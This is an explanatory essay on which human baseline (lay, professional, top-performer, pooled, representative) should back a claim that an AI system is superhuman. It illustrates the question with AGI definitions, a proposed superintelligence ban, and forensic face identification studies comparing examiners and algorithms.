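# Which human baseline should back a claim that an AI system is superhuman

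## What it means to call an AI system superhuman

An AI system is superhuman at a task if it does it better than humans do. Researchers apply the word to single skills, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein, and to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical system that would outdo people at nearly everything. The related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as capable as a person across most mental work, though writers disagree about which person to compare it with.

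Calling an AI system superhuman compares it with humans, but the phrase "better than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at what task, under what conditions or by what measure.

The task is harder to define than it looks. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) separates a task from its instances. Chess is a task, and each game against a particular opponent is an instance. Burden imagines that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur, and asks whether it would be good at chess. The answer is not obvious. A test contains only a sample of instances, so its result supports a claim about other instances only to the extent that they resemble the sample.

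Conditions include the time allowed, the instructions and the tools. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue that a self-driving car should be compared with a person who has some driver assistance, because that is the realistic alternative to the car. They consider a person driving without any modern safety technology a poor comparison. They think the right choice of tools may differ from task to task.

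In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by comparison with other people. It is not hard to write a program that plays far better. "Superhuman" therefore describes how a system compares with some people, not how well the task could be done, and it is an easy standard to meet at tasks that people do badly.

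A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test as the AI system. The comparison group is the population that the baseline is meant to represent, such as all licensed drivers or all working radiologists. A baseline may not represent its comparison group well, because the people who are easy to recruit for a test may differ from the people the claim is about.

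### Five possible comparisons

Take a phone app that names a bird from a recording of its song, and suppose it names 80 of 100 test recordings correctly. (This number and the ones that follow are invented.)

Passers-by in a city park, listening to the same recordings, might get 12 right. This is a lay baseline, which comes from people with no special training in the task. The app beats it easily, and it is the relevant comparison for a walker choosing between the app and a guess. Ecologists whose job includes counting birds by ear might average 74. This is a professional baseline, which comes from people trained and employed to do the task, and it bears on whether a nature reserve could use the app in place of a surveyor. The app beats this average narrowly, but many individual ecologists could still score above 80.

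The winner of a national birdsong contest might get 93. A top-performer baseline like this comes from the best individuals, whom the tester picks by their earlier results or from the test itself. To support a claim that no human can match it, the app would have to beat this number, and it scores lower. It also scores lower than a pooled baseline, which combines several people's judgments into one answer by averaging, voting or discussion. If five ecologists each name a species and the most common answer counts, some of their separate mistakes cancel out, and the group might reach 86. A records committee that already settles doubtful sightings by vote should ask for that comparison.

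So the app, with the same score on the same recordings, is superhuman compared with two of these groups but not with the other two.

A separate question is how well a human-machine team performs, meaning a person who sees the machine's output and then gives the final answer. In this example, an ecologist would read the app's suggestion before naming the bird. If the team gets 90, the ecologist still adds something, and the app's win over the average ecologist is no reason to do without one. If the team gets 77, the ecologist's corrections introduce more errors than they fix, and the reserve would get better records by using the app's answers unchanged.

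### Accuracy, percentile and AUC

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is the easiest measure to understand, but it means little alone because it depends on how hard the questions are. Burden notes that a system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50% on the same test, but neither may be any good if the questions were trivial. Two test-takers who both score 99% may also differ in ability if the test is too easy. Accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. If nine in ten pairs of photographs show different people, a judge can score 90% by answering "different" every time.

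Someone at the 90th percentile of a group does at least as well as 90% of its members, so a percentile depends on the group. The app's score of 80 might put it at the 70th percentile of ecologists and above the 99th percentile of passers-by. A percentile also doesn't show how far apart scores are, and getting one more recording right can move a system past many people with similar scores. High percentiles require large samples. In a test of 30 people, the top 1% is less than one person, so nobody can reliably estimate the 99th percentile from their scores.

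AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits tasks where the judge gives a degree of confidence. In face matching, the standard case here, a judge looks at two photographs and rates them from −3 (sure they show different people) to +3 (sure they show the same person). AUC is the chance that a same-person pair gets a higher rating than a different-person pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

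Suppose two judges, Ana and Ben, rate four pairs:

| Pair | Truth | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same person | +3 | +3 |
| 2 | same person | +1 | +2 |
| 3 | different people | +2 | +1 |
| 4 | different people | −2 | −2 |

The AUC is the share of comparisons in which a same-person pair is rated higher than a different-person pair. Each person's ratings give four comparisons. Ana's +3 is higher than both +2 and −2, but her +1 is higher only than −2. She rated the same-person pair higher in three of the four comparisons, so her AUC is 0.75. Ben's +3 and +2 are both higher than his +1 and −2, so his AUC is 1.0.

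If any rating above zero counts as "same person", both judges wrongly accept pair 3 and get the rest right, so both have an accuracy of 75%. Ben's mistake comes only from the choice of cut-off, because he rated every same-person pair above every different-person pair. With a cut-off of 1.5 he would make no mistakes, but no cut-off would give Ana a perfect score. For each cut-off, the curve in the measure's full name plots the share of same-person pairs that the judge accepts against the share of different-person pairs that the judge wrongly accepts.

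AUC is useful for comparing people with algorithms because it depends only on the order of the similarity scores, and an algorithm may produce scores on a scale no person would use. A 2018 face identification study, for instance, used AUC to put forensic examiners, students and algorithms on one scale. But a court or a border officer eventually needs a yes or a no, and an AUC does not show how often that answer will be wrong.

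### Published definitions disagree about the humans

Morris and colleagues proposed a scale for AI systems that other researchers still borrow from, although its 2023 ratings of particular products are out of date. A "Competent" system performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system ("Virtuoso" in earlier versions) at the 99th. A system reaches the top level, "Superhuman", only if it outperforms 100% of humans. Their example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, which they place above the world's top scientists at that one task.

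The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. This rule is sensible, but a few paragraphs later the paper uses something close to a lay baseline. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are of higher quality than most people are able to draw. Most people cannot draw well, so beating them is much easier than reaching the 90th percentile of adults who can.

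"100% of humans" covers every individual but does not mention groups. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) address groups in *From AGI to ASI*, a later Google DeepMind report that shares two authors with the earlier paper. They ask "compared to which humans?" and set AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. For ASI, they require a system to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. To illustrate the scale, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

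The human baseline has a fixed date because people become more capable with better tools, so an undated baseline would keep moving. In the extreme case, humans could match any ASI by building one and using it. Genewein and colleagues also consider defining a system as an ASI once it does practically as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. They think this could be a much higher bar, and they keep the comparison against experts.

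The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, needed a definition precise enough to make forecasts about. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, compared with people's performance in 2025, and at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050.

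That uses the 90th percentile, as the "Expert" level of the 2023 scale does, but of a different group. The 90th percentile of professional writers is a much higher bar than the 90th percentile of adults who can write fluent English. The survey write-up is also inconsistent. A footnote to its phrase "AGI timelines" describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In an occupation with 100,000 employees, about 10,000 people are above the 90th percentile, and a system that fits the footnote would have to beat all of them.

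Other definitions of AGI set a lower standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. A reader learns little from a report that experts expect AGI by a given year without knowing which human baseline the experts had in mind.

### When a law or a safety limit depends on the comparison

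In research, a vague comparison mostly leads to people misunderstanding each other, but it matters more in a criminal statute. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would prohibit superintelligent AI outright, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

Public descriptions of what the bill would prohibit differ. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the bill covers systems whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many different kinds of task. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives the definition as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*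 quotes a statement from Sanders's office that refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

The difference between matching and exceeding humans matters. If the humans in question are median adults, a system that Genewein and colleagues would call only AGI is already a banned superintelligence under "match or exceed". None of the three wordings specifies whether they are median adults. If they are, the ban arguably covers products already on sale, since Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough. If the baseline is instead large teams of experts, the ban might not cover any system for years.

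The bill has other triggers. One is the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which requires no human baseline. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill also lists six "precursor" traits, any one of which is enough to make a system illegal. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Reason, whose article is hostile to the bill, argues that this trait alone would outlaw today's leading systems, because the sponsors state in their press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that reading is right, most bans would rest on the precursor list, and a court might never have to decide which humans to use as the baseline.

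In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want AI labs to agree on these limits and to require safeguards before each step up in capability. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes the two principles in full in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), and dismisses them as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

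That verdict is harsh, since the second principle would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past each threshold. But the principles do not specify which people "relative to people" refers to, and neither does the measure that goes with them, perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it is lower when the model gave more probability to the words that actually came next. It is calculated from a model and a body of text, without any comparison to people. To turn it into a limit relative to people, someone would have to give people the same text to predict, and would first have to decide which people to recruit, for example schoolchildren or copy editors.

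## A face identification test whose verdict depends on the baseline

Face identification means deciding whether two images show the same person. Most people do this well with faces they know and much worse with strangers. *Face masks and fake masks* (Ritchie, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which even passport officers and police officers did poorly with unfamiliar faces. When the answer may be used as evidence in court, investigators can turn to a forensic facial examiner, a professional trained to compare face images thoroughly. An examiner typically takes days or weeks to make one identification.

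In 2009, a National Research Council report stressed the need to measure how accurate forensic examiners are. Before 2018, researchers had rarely done this for face examiners, and nobody had compared them with face recognition algorithms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and three universities then did both. Their study is unusually good evidence on baselines because people of very different skill took the same test as the algorithms.

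### Five groups of people and four algorithms

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, tested 184 people in five groups:

- 57 forensic facial examiners from five continents, whose conclusions can support expert testimony
- 30 forensic facial reviewers, who also compare faces professionally but work faster and less rigorously, for example to find leads in a criminal case
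- 13 super-recognizers, people with exceptional natural ability to identify faces (the study's rule for selecting them was too loose, in the view of Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*)
- 53 fingerprint examiners, who have forensic training but none in comparing faces
- 31 undergraduates, who stood in for the general public

The facial examiners and reviewers provide professional baselines, and the students provide a lay baseline. The fingerprint examiners are harder to classify. They count as lay people for faces, but they compare images for a living and know what a careful comparison involves.

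The test had only 20 pairs of photographs because examiners had told the researchers beforehand that they were willing to compare that many over three months. Twelve pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people, and the uneven split prevented anyone from working out the last answers by elimination. Participants rated each pair on a scale from −3 to +3, with wording close to what examiners use in their reports. A rating of +3 meant that "the observations strongly support that it is the same person".

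Examiners and reviewers worked in their own laboratories with their usual tools and methods. Super-recognizers and fingerprint examiners also had three months and could use any image software on their computers. Students took the test in a single session, viewing one pair at a time on a monitor at a fixed size. Each pair stayed on the screen until they answered.

The four algorithms were deep convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to recognize images from many examples, in this case often millions of photographs of faces. Phillips and colleagues called them A2015, A2016, A2017a and A2017b, after the years in which they appeared. Each one turns a face into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, then scores how similar two faces are by comparing their lists. Anyone could download A2015, and the other three came from a University of Maryland group that took part in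 the study. The researchers checked that no algorithm had trained on pictures from the collection used for the test.

Median accuracy, measured by AUC, was 0.93 for examiners, 0.87 for reviewers, 0.83 for super-recognizers, 0.76 for fingerprint examiners and 0.68 for students. The four algorithms, from oldest to newest, scored 0.68, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.96. In about two years, algorithms went from matching the median student to slightly outperforming the median examiner.

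Individual scores varied widely around the group medians. At least one examiner, one reviewer and one super-recognizer scored below the median student, and every group except the students had at least one member who made no errors. The differences among examiners, reviewers and super-recognizers were not statistically significant, so the order of those three groups could be due to who happened to take part.

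### One algorithm in ten comparisons

The table compares the best algorithm, A2017b, which has an AUC of 0.96, with the baselines that Phillips and colleagues measured. The baseline AUCs are medians, except for the best examiner's. For fusion, the researchers averaged several people's independent ratings of each pair.

| Compared with | AUC | Result for A2017b |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 0.68 | Ahead, at about the 98th percentile of students |
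| One fingerprint examiner | 0.76 | Ahead |
| One super-recognizer | 0.83 | Ahead, but 23% of super-recognizers beat it |
| One reviewer | 0.87 | Ahead, but 13% of reviewers beat it |
| Ten students, fused | 0.88 | Ahead |
| One examiner | 0.93 | Slightly ahead, but 35% of examiners beat it |
| The best examiner | 1.0 | Behind |
| Three super-recognizers, fused | 1.0 | Behind |
| Four examiners, fused | 1.0 | Behind |
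| One examiner fused with A2017b | 1.0 | Behind |

A company selling A2017b could truthfully advertise that it outperforms the typical forensic examiner, and a defense lawyer could correctly reply that 20 of the 57 examiners did better. NIST quotes Phillips as saying that the best algorithms "perform as well as a highly trained professional", which is a fair description of the median but leaves out those 20.

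To produce the fused scores, the researchers drew people at random from one group, averaged their ratings for each pair of photographs and calculated an AUC from the averages. They did this 100 times for each number of people from two to ten. Super-recognizers needed the fewest people to reach a perfect median score, with 0.83 for one person, 0.98 for two and 1.0 for three. Examiners needed four. Ten reviewers reached 0.98, and ten fingerprint examiners reached 0.97.

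The pooled judgments of ten students scored only 0.88, less than one typical examiner and well below A2017b. A pooled baseline is therefore not always demanding, and someone could make the algorithm beat "the combined judgment of ten people" by choosing students. Two reviewers together, or seven fingerprint examiners together, were about as accurate as one facial examiner.

For the last row, the researchers converted the algorithm's similarity scores to the range of the human ratings and averaged them with the ratings of each of the 57 examiners in turn. A median of 1.0 means that in at least half of these combinations, every same-person pair scored higher than every different-person pair. Combining an examiner with this algorithm was more accurate than combining two examiners. Combining an examiner with A2016 or A2017a was about as accurate as combining two examiners, and adding A2015 to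 an examiner did not improve accuracy.

No examiner saw the algorithm's scores. The result comes from an average that the researchers calculated afterwards, so it doesn't show how accurate an examiner would be if they could see the algorithm's answer. NIST acknowledges that the study did not test the combination under real casework conditions.

### How much twenty pairs can show

The test's 12 same-person pairs and 8 different-person pairs give 12 × 8 = 96 possible pairings of one same-person pair with one different-person pair. The AUC is the share of these pairings that a judge orders correctly, so each one is worth about 0.01. A2017b's score of 0.96 means it ordered 92 correctly, and the median examiner's 0.93 corresponds to about 89. The algorithm therefore leads the median examiner by about three pairings.

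Even that overstates the evidence, because the pairings are not independent. Each different-person pair appears in 12 of them. Suppose an examiner orders everything correctly except for one pair of strangers who look alike. If the examiner rates the strangers as more alike than 7 of the 12 same-person pairs, 7 pairings are wrong and the AUC is 89/96, or 0.93. If it is only 4 of the 12, the AUC is 92/96, or 0.96. The whole difference between the median examiner and the best algorithm could therefore come from how an examiner rated a single pair of photographs.

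The algorithm's lead over the students is much better supported. The students' score of 0.68 corresponds to about 65 correct pairings, 27 fewer than the algorithm's 92. One misjudged pair of photographs can make at most 12 pairings wrong, so a gap of that size would require at least three misjudged pairs. The same test can be large enough to support a claim against a lay baseline but too small to support one against a professional baseline.

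The 98th percentile is a rough estimate. With only 31 students, Phillips and colleagues could not read the percentile directly from the scores, so they fitted a bell curve to the students' AUCs and calculated where the algorithm would fall on it. Their published figures imply a curve with a mean of about 0.67 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 0.14. That curve puts nearly 1% of students above an AUC of 1.0, the maximum possible score, so even an algorithm that made no mistakes would be placed at only about the 99th percentile. A2017b clearly did better than nearly all the students, but we can't tell from these data whether it was at the 98th percentile or, say, the 96th.

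The test was too easy to separate the best performers, a problem called a ceiling effect. Four fused examiners, three fused super-recognizers and one examiner fused with A2017b all had a median of 1.0, so the test can't show which of them is most accurate. An algorithm could at best have tied with them.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, a regular NIST evaluation, ran the same 20 pairs on about 130 newer algorithms. Some separated the same-person pairs from the different-person pairs perfectly, which tied the best human scores from 2018. Others failed to do so only because the software could not process one of the photographs, for instance because it didn't detect a face. Grother and colleagues warn that with only 20 pairs, the results might change substantially on a larger or different set. The same warning applies equally to the human scores.

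The choice of photographs matters too. Phillips and colleagues started with 9,307 pictures of 507 people, taken at the University of Notre Dame over one academic year, and selected difficult pairs in several steps. They used three leading algorithms from a 2006 competition to sort the pairs by difficulty. From the harder ones, they kept those that had caused the most errors among the best quarter of students in earlier experiments. They also drew on a special set of pairs that the 2006 algorithms got backwards, scoring every same-person pair lower than every different-person pair. Finally, they considered which pairs examiners had found difficult when given only 30 seconds.

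As a result, none of the scores measure performance on ordinary photographs. A student who scored 0.68 on this test might do much better on random pairs of faces, and so might the examiners and the algorithms. It is hard to say whether the selection favored people or machines overall. The researchers picked pairs that people had misjudged and pairs that algorithms had misjudged, but those algorithms were about ten years older than the ones they tested. If the new networks had different weaknesses from the old ones, the selection lowered people's scores more than the networks' scores.

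The facial examiners had three months and the students had one session, but time alone is unlikely to explain why the facial examiners did better. The fingerprint examiners also had three months, and they scored 0.76 against the facial examiners' 0.93. The extra time may explain part of the smaller gap between fingerprint examiners and students, along with motivation and the habit of looking closely. A developer who wanted a low lay baseline would choose the students, but the fingerprint examiners would probably be a fairer test of untrained people.

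Comparing the best of four algorithms with the median of 57 examiners also favors the algorithm. A2017b loses to the best examiner, and in a comparison of typical algorithms with typical examiners, the other three algorithms would lower the result. Comparing the best algorithm with the median examiner still makes sense for a police force deciding what to buy, because it can run the best algorithm on every case but can't send every case to the best examiner. But the force would need to know which algorithm is best before seeing the results on its own cases.

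Phillips and colleagues separately counted wrong answers given with high confidence, the errors that matter most in court. Facial examiners gave the strongest same-person rating to 0.9% of the different-person pairs (about 4 ratings out of 456) and the strongest different-people rating to 1.8% of the same-person pairs. Students made such errors much more often. The algorithms have no equivalent figure because the researchers didn't set a cut-off for counting a similarity score as a confident match.

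### Masked faces

Noyes, Moreton and colleagues (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face Identification*, ran a similar comparison seven years later with harder images. Each of the 20 pairs had one photograph of a bare face and one of a masked face. Ten pairs showed the same person and ten showed different people. The masks were real, and Noyes and colleagues note that Ritchie and colleagues had found algorithms less accurate with real masks than with digitally added ones.

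The participants were 61 examiners working alone, 39 professional teams and 84 members of the public, whom the researchers recruited online as controls. Each team had at least two people, mostly examiners, and followed its agency's normal practice. Some teams may have discussed each pair, while others may have averaged separate judgments or divided up the work. The teams therefore provide a pooled baseline, but the method of pooling may have differed between teams. Examiners and teams had eight weeks to complete the test, while controls did it in one sitting, without a time limit for each pair.

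The researchers also tested six algorithms, none of which had been designed for masks. The results in AUC were as follows:

| Group | Number | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 84 | 0.65 |
| Examiners | 61 | 0.88 |
| Professional teams | 39 | 0.95 |
| Algorithms | 6 | 0.98 |

AdaFace and two systems from the University of Surrey and Imperial College London scored a perfect 1.0. FaceNet scored 0.97, VGG2 0.96 and ArcFace 0.88. Noyes and colleagues point out that the algorithms that scored below 1.0 all dated from 2019 or earlier.

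By these medians, the algorithms beat every human baseline, including the pooled one. But the differences between algorithms and examiners (p = 0.276) and between algorithms and teams (p = 1) were not statistically significant. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually call a difference significant when it is below 0.05. Algorithms, examiners and teams all did significantly better than the controls.

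The difference between 0.98 and 0.88 was not significant mainly because there were only six algorithms. Noyes and colleagues used a test that ranks all 190 scores together and compares the average rank of each group. By the standard formula, six algorithms have to rank about 46 places higher than 61 examiners, on average, to reach the usual threshold for significance. With 61 algorithms instead of six, a lead of about 25 places in a ranking of 245 would have been enough. Both leads would have to be larger after a correction for comparing several pairs of groups.

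The algorithms also had little room to rank above the examiners. Controls took most of the lower places in the ranking, so the examiners already ranked fairly high. ArcFace scored no better than the median examiner and lowered the algorithms' average rank. Three algorithms had perfect scores, so the test could not measure how much better than the people they might have been on a harder test.

The lack of a significant difference is therefore no evidence that algorithms and examiners are equally good. The comparison also tests whether face algorithms in general, including some that are many years old, outperform examiners in general, which few people would ask. The researchers chose these six algorithms because they had access to them and wanted a mix of older and newer systems. A police laboratory considering AdaFace would want to know how AdaFace compares with its own examiners, and the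 average rank of a group that includes FaceNet, from 2015, helps little with that.

Noyes and colleagues also compared algorithms, teams and examiners individually, but only with the controls. Five of the six algorithms were significantly better than the controls, as were 25 of the 39 teams and 22 of the 61 individual examiners. So this test could not distinguish most individual examiners from the general public, although examiners as a group were clearly better. The controls' scores varied widely, and 20 pairs are too few to judge one person's ability well.

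There are also reasons to discount the algorithms' lead. With ten pairs of each kind there are 100 pairings, so the gap between the algorithms and the teams is again about three of them. This time the selection of photographs also worked against people. Three human reviewers removed pairs that looked easy. The researchers then tested 50 members of the public on the remaining 57 pairs and kept the ones those people found hardest. In that trial, people got only 51% of the chosen pairs right, which is about chance. Nobody removed the pairs that algorithms found easy. If the researchers had kept the pairs that were hardest for FaceNet, the algorithms would probably have scored lower and the people higher.

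Teams gave a wrong answer for 9% of pairs and examiners for 16%, a significant difference, although the two groups' AUCs did not differ significantly. Teams were somewhat more willing to choose zero, the rating on the 11-point scale that meant the images supported neither answer. In forensic work, an inconclusive answer is better than a wrong one. The algorithms could not give an inconclusive answer, so a laboratory that cares mainly about avoiding false identifications would need to set a rule for when the algorithm should decline to answer, and then compare error rates again.

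### Face algorithms and the best people in 2025 and 2026

The algorithms that governments and companies now buy are far more accurate than those of 2018. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) report that on images of the kind governments use, such as passport-style photographs, modern systems can miss fewer than 1% of true matches while wrongly accepting fewer than one in a million pairs of different people. They describe this accuracy as superhuman. A 20-pair test can't measure errors that rare, and an examiner couldn't realistically compare a million pairs by hand.

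Several researchers go further and place the algorithms level with the best individuals. Dunn, Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition*, write that the networks are now "at least equivalent to the very best human performers". That sentence is background to an experiment on super-recognizers' eye movements, which did not test people against networks. Roddel (2026), in *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, quotes Ahmed Abbasi of the University of Notre Dame: "Top-tier AI is now as good as the best human experts". Abbasi's study compared algorithms with 4,000 participants of varying ability, and Roddel's article mentions no group of experts among them. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, a reanalysis of fusion, are more guarded and describe present-day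 face recognition as superior to humans "in some cases".

Ramon and Vowels disagree, writing in July 2026 that how well super-recognizers perform relative to face recognition technology "remains unanswered". They studied Berlin police officers, using authentic police material, and say nobody has investigated whether super-recognizers could add to the technology's performance on such material.

The disagreement is partly about the kind of image. There is a strong case that algorithms at least match the best people on clear, front-facing photographs. The best algorithms have reached perfect scores on both of the 20-pair tests, and their error rates on large collections are tiny. But there is no direct test in which the best people and the best current algorithms compare the same large set of images and neither gets a perfect score. There is even less evidence for poor surveillance footage.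 Noyes and colleagues mention NIST tests in which some algorithms did very badly when both faces wore masks, and Roddel reports that accuracy falls for racial groups that were rare in a system's training data. A claim that an algorithm beats the best people should therefore specify the kind of image as well as the people.

An algorithm that is far more accurate overall than an ordinary person can still make mistakes that the person would catch. Edakoth and colleagues selected pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms would wrongly accept as the same person. They mixed these pairs with some true matches and showed them to 801 untrained volunteers, who did not see the algorithms' decisions. At the strictest security setting in the study, where an algorithm makes very few false matches, the volunteers recognized about 80% of the mismatched pairs as different people. At the loosest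 setting, they recognized more than 90%.

This doesn't make the volunteers better than the algorithms, and Edakoth and colleagues did not set out to compare the two. They chose the different-person pairs because the algorithms got them wrong, so the algorithms' accuracy on those pairs was zero by design. The volunteers also failed to recognize a third of the true matches. If a border agency let the volunteers overrule the algorithm on such pairs, they would stop most of the impostors the algorithm had let through, but also turn away many of the travelers it had correctly identified.

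## Comparing with untrained people

A lay baseline is the right choice when ordinary people do the task themselves, as with driving or reading a letter, or when the claim is about human ability in general, as most claims about AGI are. It can also suit specialist work when the user has no access to a specialist. For example, a tenant who can't afford a lawyer mainly wants to know whether a chatbot understands a lease better than they do.

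For most specialist tasks, though, beating untrained people shows little. Suppose a program gets 40% on a multiple-choice exam in Finnish law, written in Finnish. With four options per question, people who can't read Finnish will get about 25% by guessing. The program would outscore nearly everyone on Earth, but it would probably fail the exam. A lay baseline close to chance is a warning sign that the test mostly measures whether people have had the training, so a system that has learned even a little of the subject will beat them.

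### Finding people who represent the comparison group

Many lay baselines use convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to recruit. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, criticize AI researchers for relying on graduate students, collaborators and online crowdworkers. These groups tend to be more Western, more educated and richer than the world's population. The undergraduates in the 2018 face study were also a convenience sample.

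Using students or crowdworkers can bias the human baseline in either direction. Students are used to test questions, so they probably set the bar too high for arithmetic puzzles, but they may set it too low for judging a mortgage offer. Crowdworkers vary more in age, but they have an incentive to answer quickly. Some may now pass the questions to a chatbot, in which case the baseline partly measures AI performance.

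Even within one paper, "human" can refer to very different people. *VISTA* (2026), which tests AI systems on visual puzzles and games, uses several human samples, including one of 486 members of the public, one of 106 people recruited online, and one of 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, recommends a better baseline: a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. The sample is meant to cover the full range of human ability, but it is limited by age and education so that the results bear on real tasks, which often need knowledge that people acquire by adulthood and through schooling. People and AI systems would get the same instructions, answer format and tools. Researchers would then calculate what percentage of the sample the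 system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition.

The education requirement makes this baseline harder to beat than a sample of all adults, so a claim based on it should refer to adults who finished secondary school, not to "humans". The proposal describes a system above the median on all ten faculties as able to match at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately but not necessarily of all ten together, because the people it beats at memory are not all the people it beats at attention. If the ten abilities were unrelated, a system just above each median would beat only about one person in a thousand at all ten (0.5 multiplied by itself ten times). Real abilities are correlated, but with bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every two faculties, the figure would still be only one person in eleven.

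To build a representative baseline, a researcher defines the comparison group, for example Canadian adults who finished secondary school, and looks up its make-up by age, sex, region and first language. The researcher then draws people at random from a list that covers the group or, if no such list exists, fills a quota for each category. Weighting can correct the remaining imbalance. Suppose 70% of the volunteers are under 40 and average 80% on the test, while the older 30% average 60%. The raw average is 74%. If only 40% of the comparison group is under 40, the weighted average is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 60 = 68%. An AI system that scored 71% would be below the raw average but above the weighted one.

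Weighting works only for traits that the researcher recorded. If people who enjoy puzzles are more likely to sign up for a puzzle test, the weighted score will still be too high. Researchers can check for this by including a few questions from a large national survey and seeing whether the volunteers do better on them than the survey's respondents did.

The sample must also be big enough to support the claim. If a system beats exactly half of 100 people, it could plausibly be anywhere from the 40th to the 60th percentile of the comparison group. With 1,000 people, the range narrows to the 47th to 53rd percentile.

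### A difficulty scale for the whole world

Giving every new test to a representative sample of humanity would be impossibly expensive. Romero and colleagues propose a difficulty scale that refers to the world's population, so that researchers could compare an AI system with humanity even on tests that no person has taken. The level of a question is

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population who would answer correctly and B is the base of the scale. Take a question that 2% of people would get right, with a base of 10. Then L = −log₁₀(0.02) = 1.7. As a check, 10 to the power 1.7 is about 50, and 2% is one person in 50. A question that everyone gets right is at level 0, and each further level means that a tenth as many people succeed.

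An AI system that reliably answers questions at level 1.7 can do something that about one person in 50 can do, whichever test the questions came from. That is more informative than saying that it scored above the human average on a particular test.

The base can be a number other than 10. Romero and colleagues had a language model rate each question on 18 kinds of demand, using written criteria, then looked for the base that made the ratings match the estimated success rates. The base was about 5 for knowledge and about 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes a competent person. A question with a 2% success rate would be at level 2.4 on the knowledge scale and 1.1 on the volume scale, so a level is hard to interpret without its base.

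Finding p is difficult because nobody has tested the world's population. Romero and colleagues started with human results from five sources, including PISA, an international school test for 15-year-olds, and UK Biobank, a health study of middle-aged and older adults in Britain. For each question, they gave a language model the text, the correct answer, the success rate in the original sample and a description of the people in it. They then asked the model to estimate the success rate for the whole world, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health. In one example, 19% of PISA pupils could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and the model had to estimate the percentage of all living people who could.

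To validate the method, the researchers gave the five models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and had them estimate the known rate for the entire sample. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, a school test of mathematics and science taken in dozens of countries, they were off by 12 to 16 points.

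The TIMSS result is worse than it looks, because a much cruder method does about as well. Assuming that everyone has the same success rate as the subgroup gives an average error of about 13 points. Three of the five models had larger errors, and the other two did only slightly better. This comparison is approximate because the crude method's figure is an average over countries. On ICAR, the models did better than the crude method, which was off by about 7 points.

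This check is also far easier than the real task. Each subgroup was part of the sample whose rate the model had to estimate, so the two rates were bound to be similar. There is no true figure for the world's population to check against, but the models' estimates can be compared with each other, and they disagree badly. On 57 TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's world estimates differed from the pupils' results by 9 points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. DeepSeek's estimates must therefore differ from each of the other models' by at least 34 points on average.

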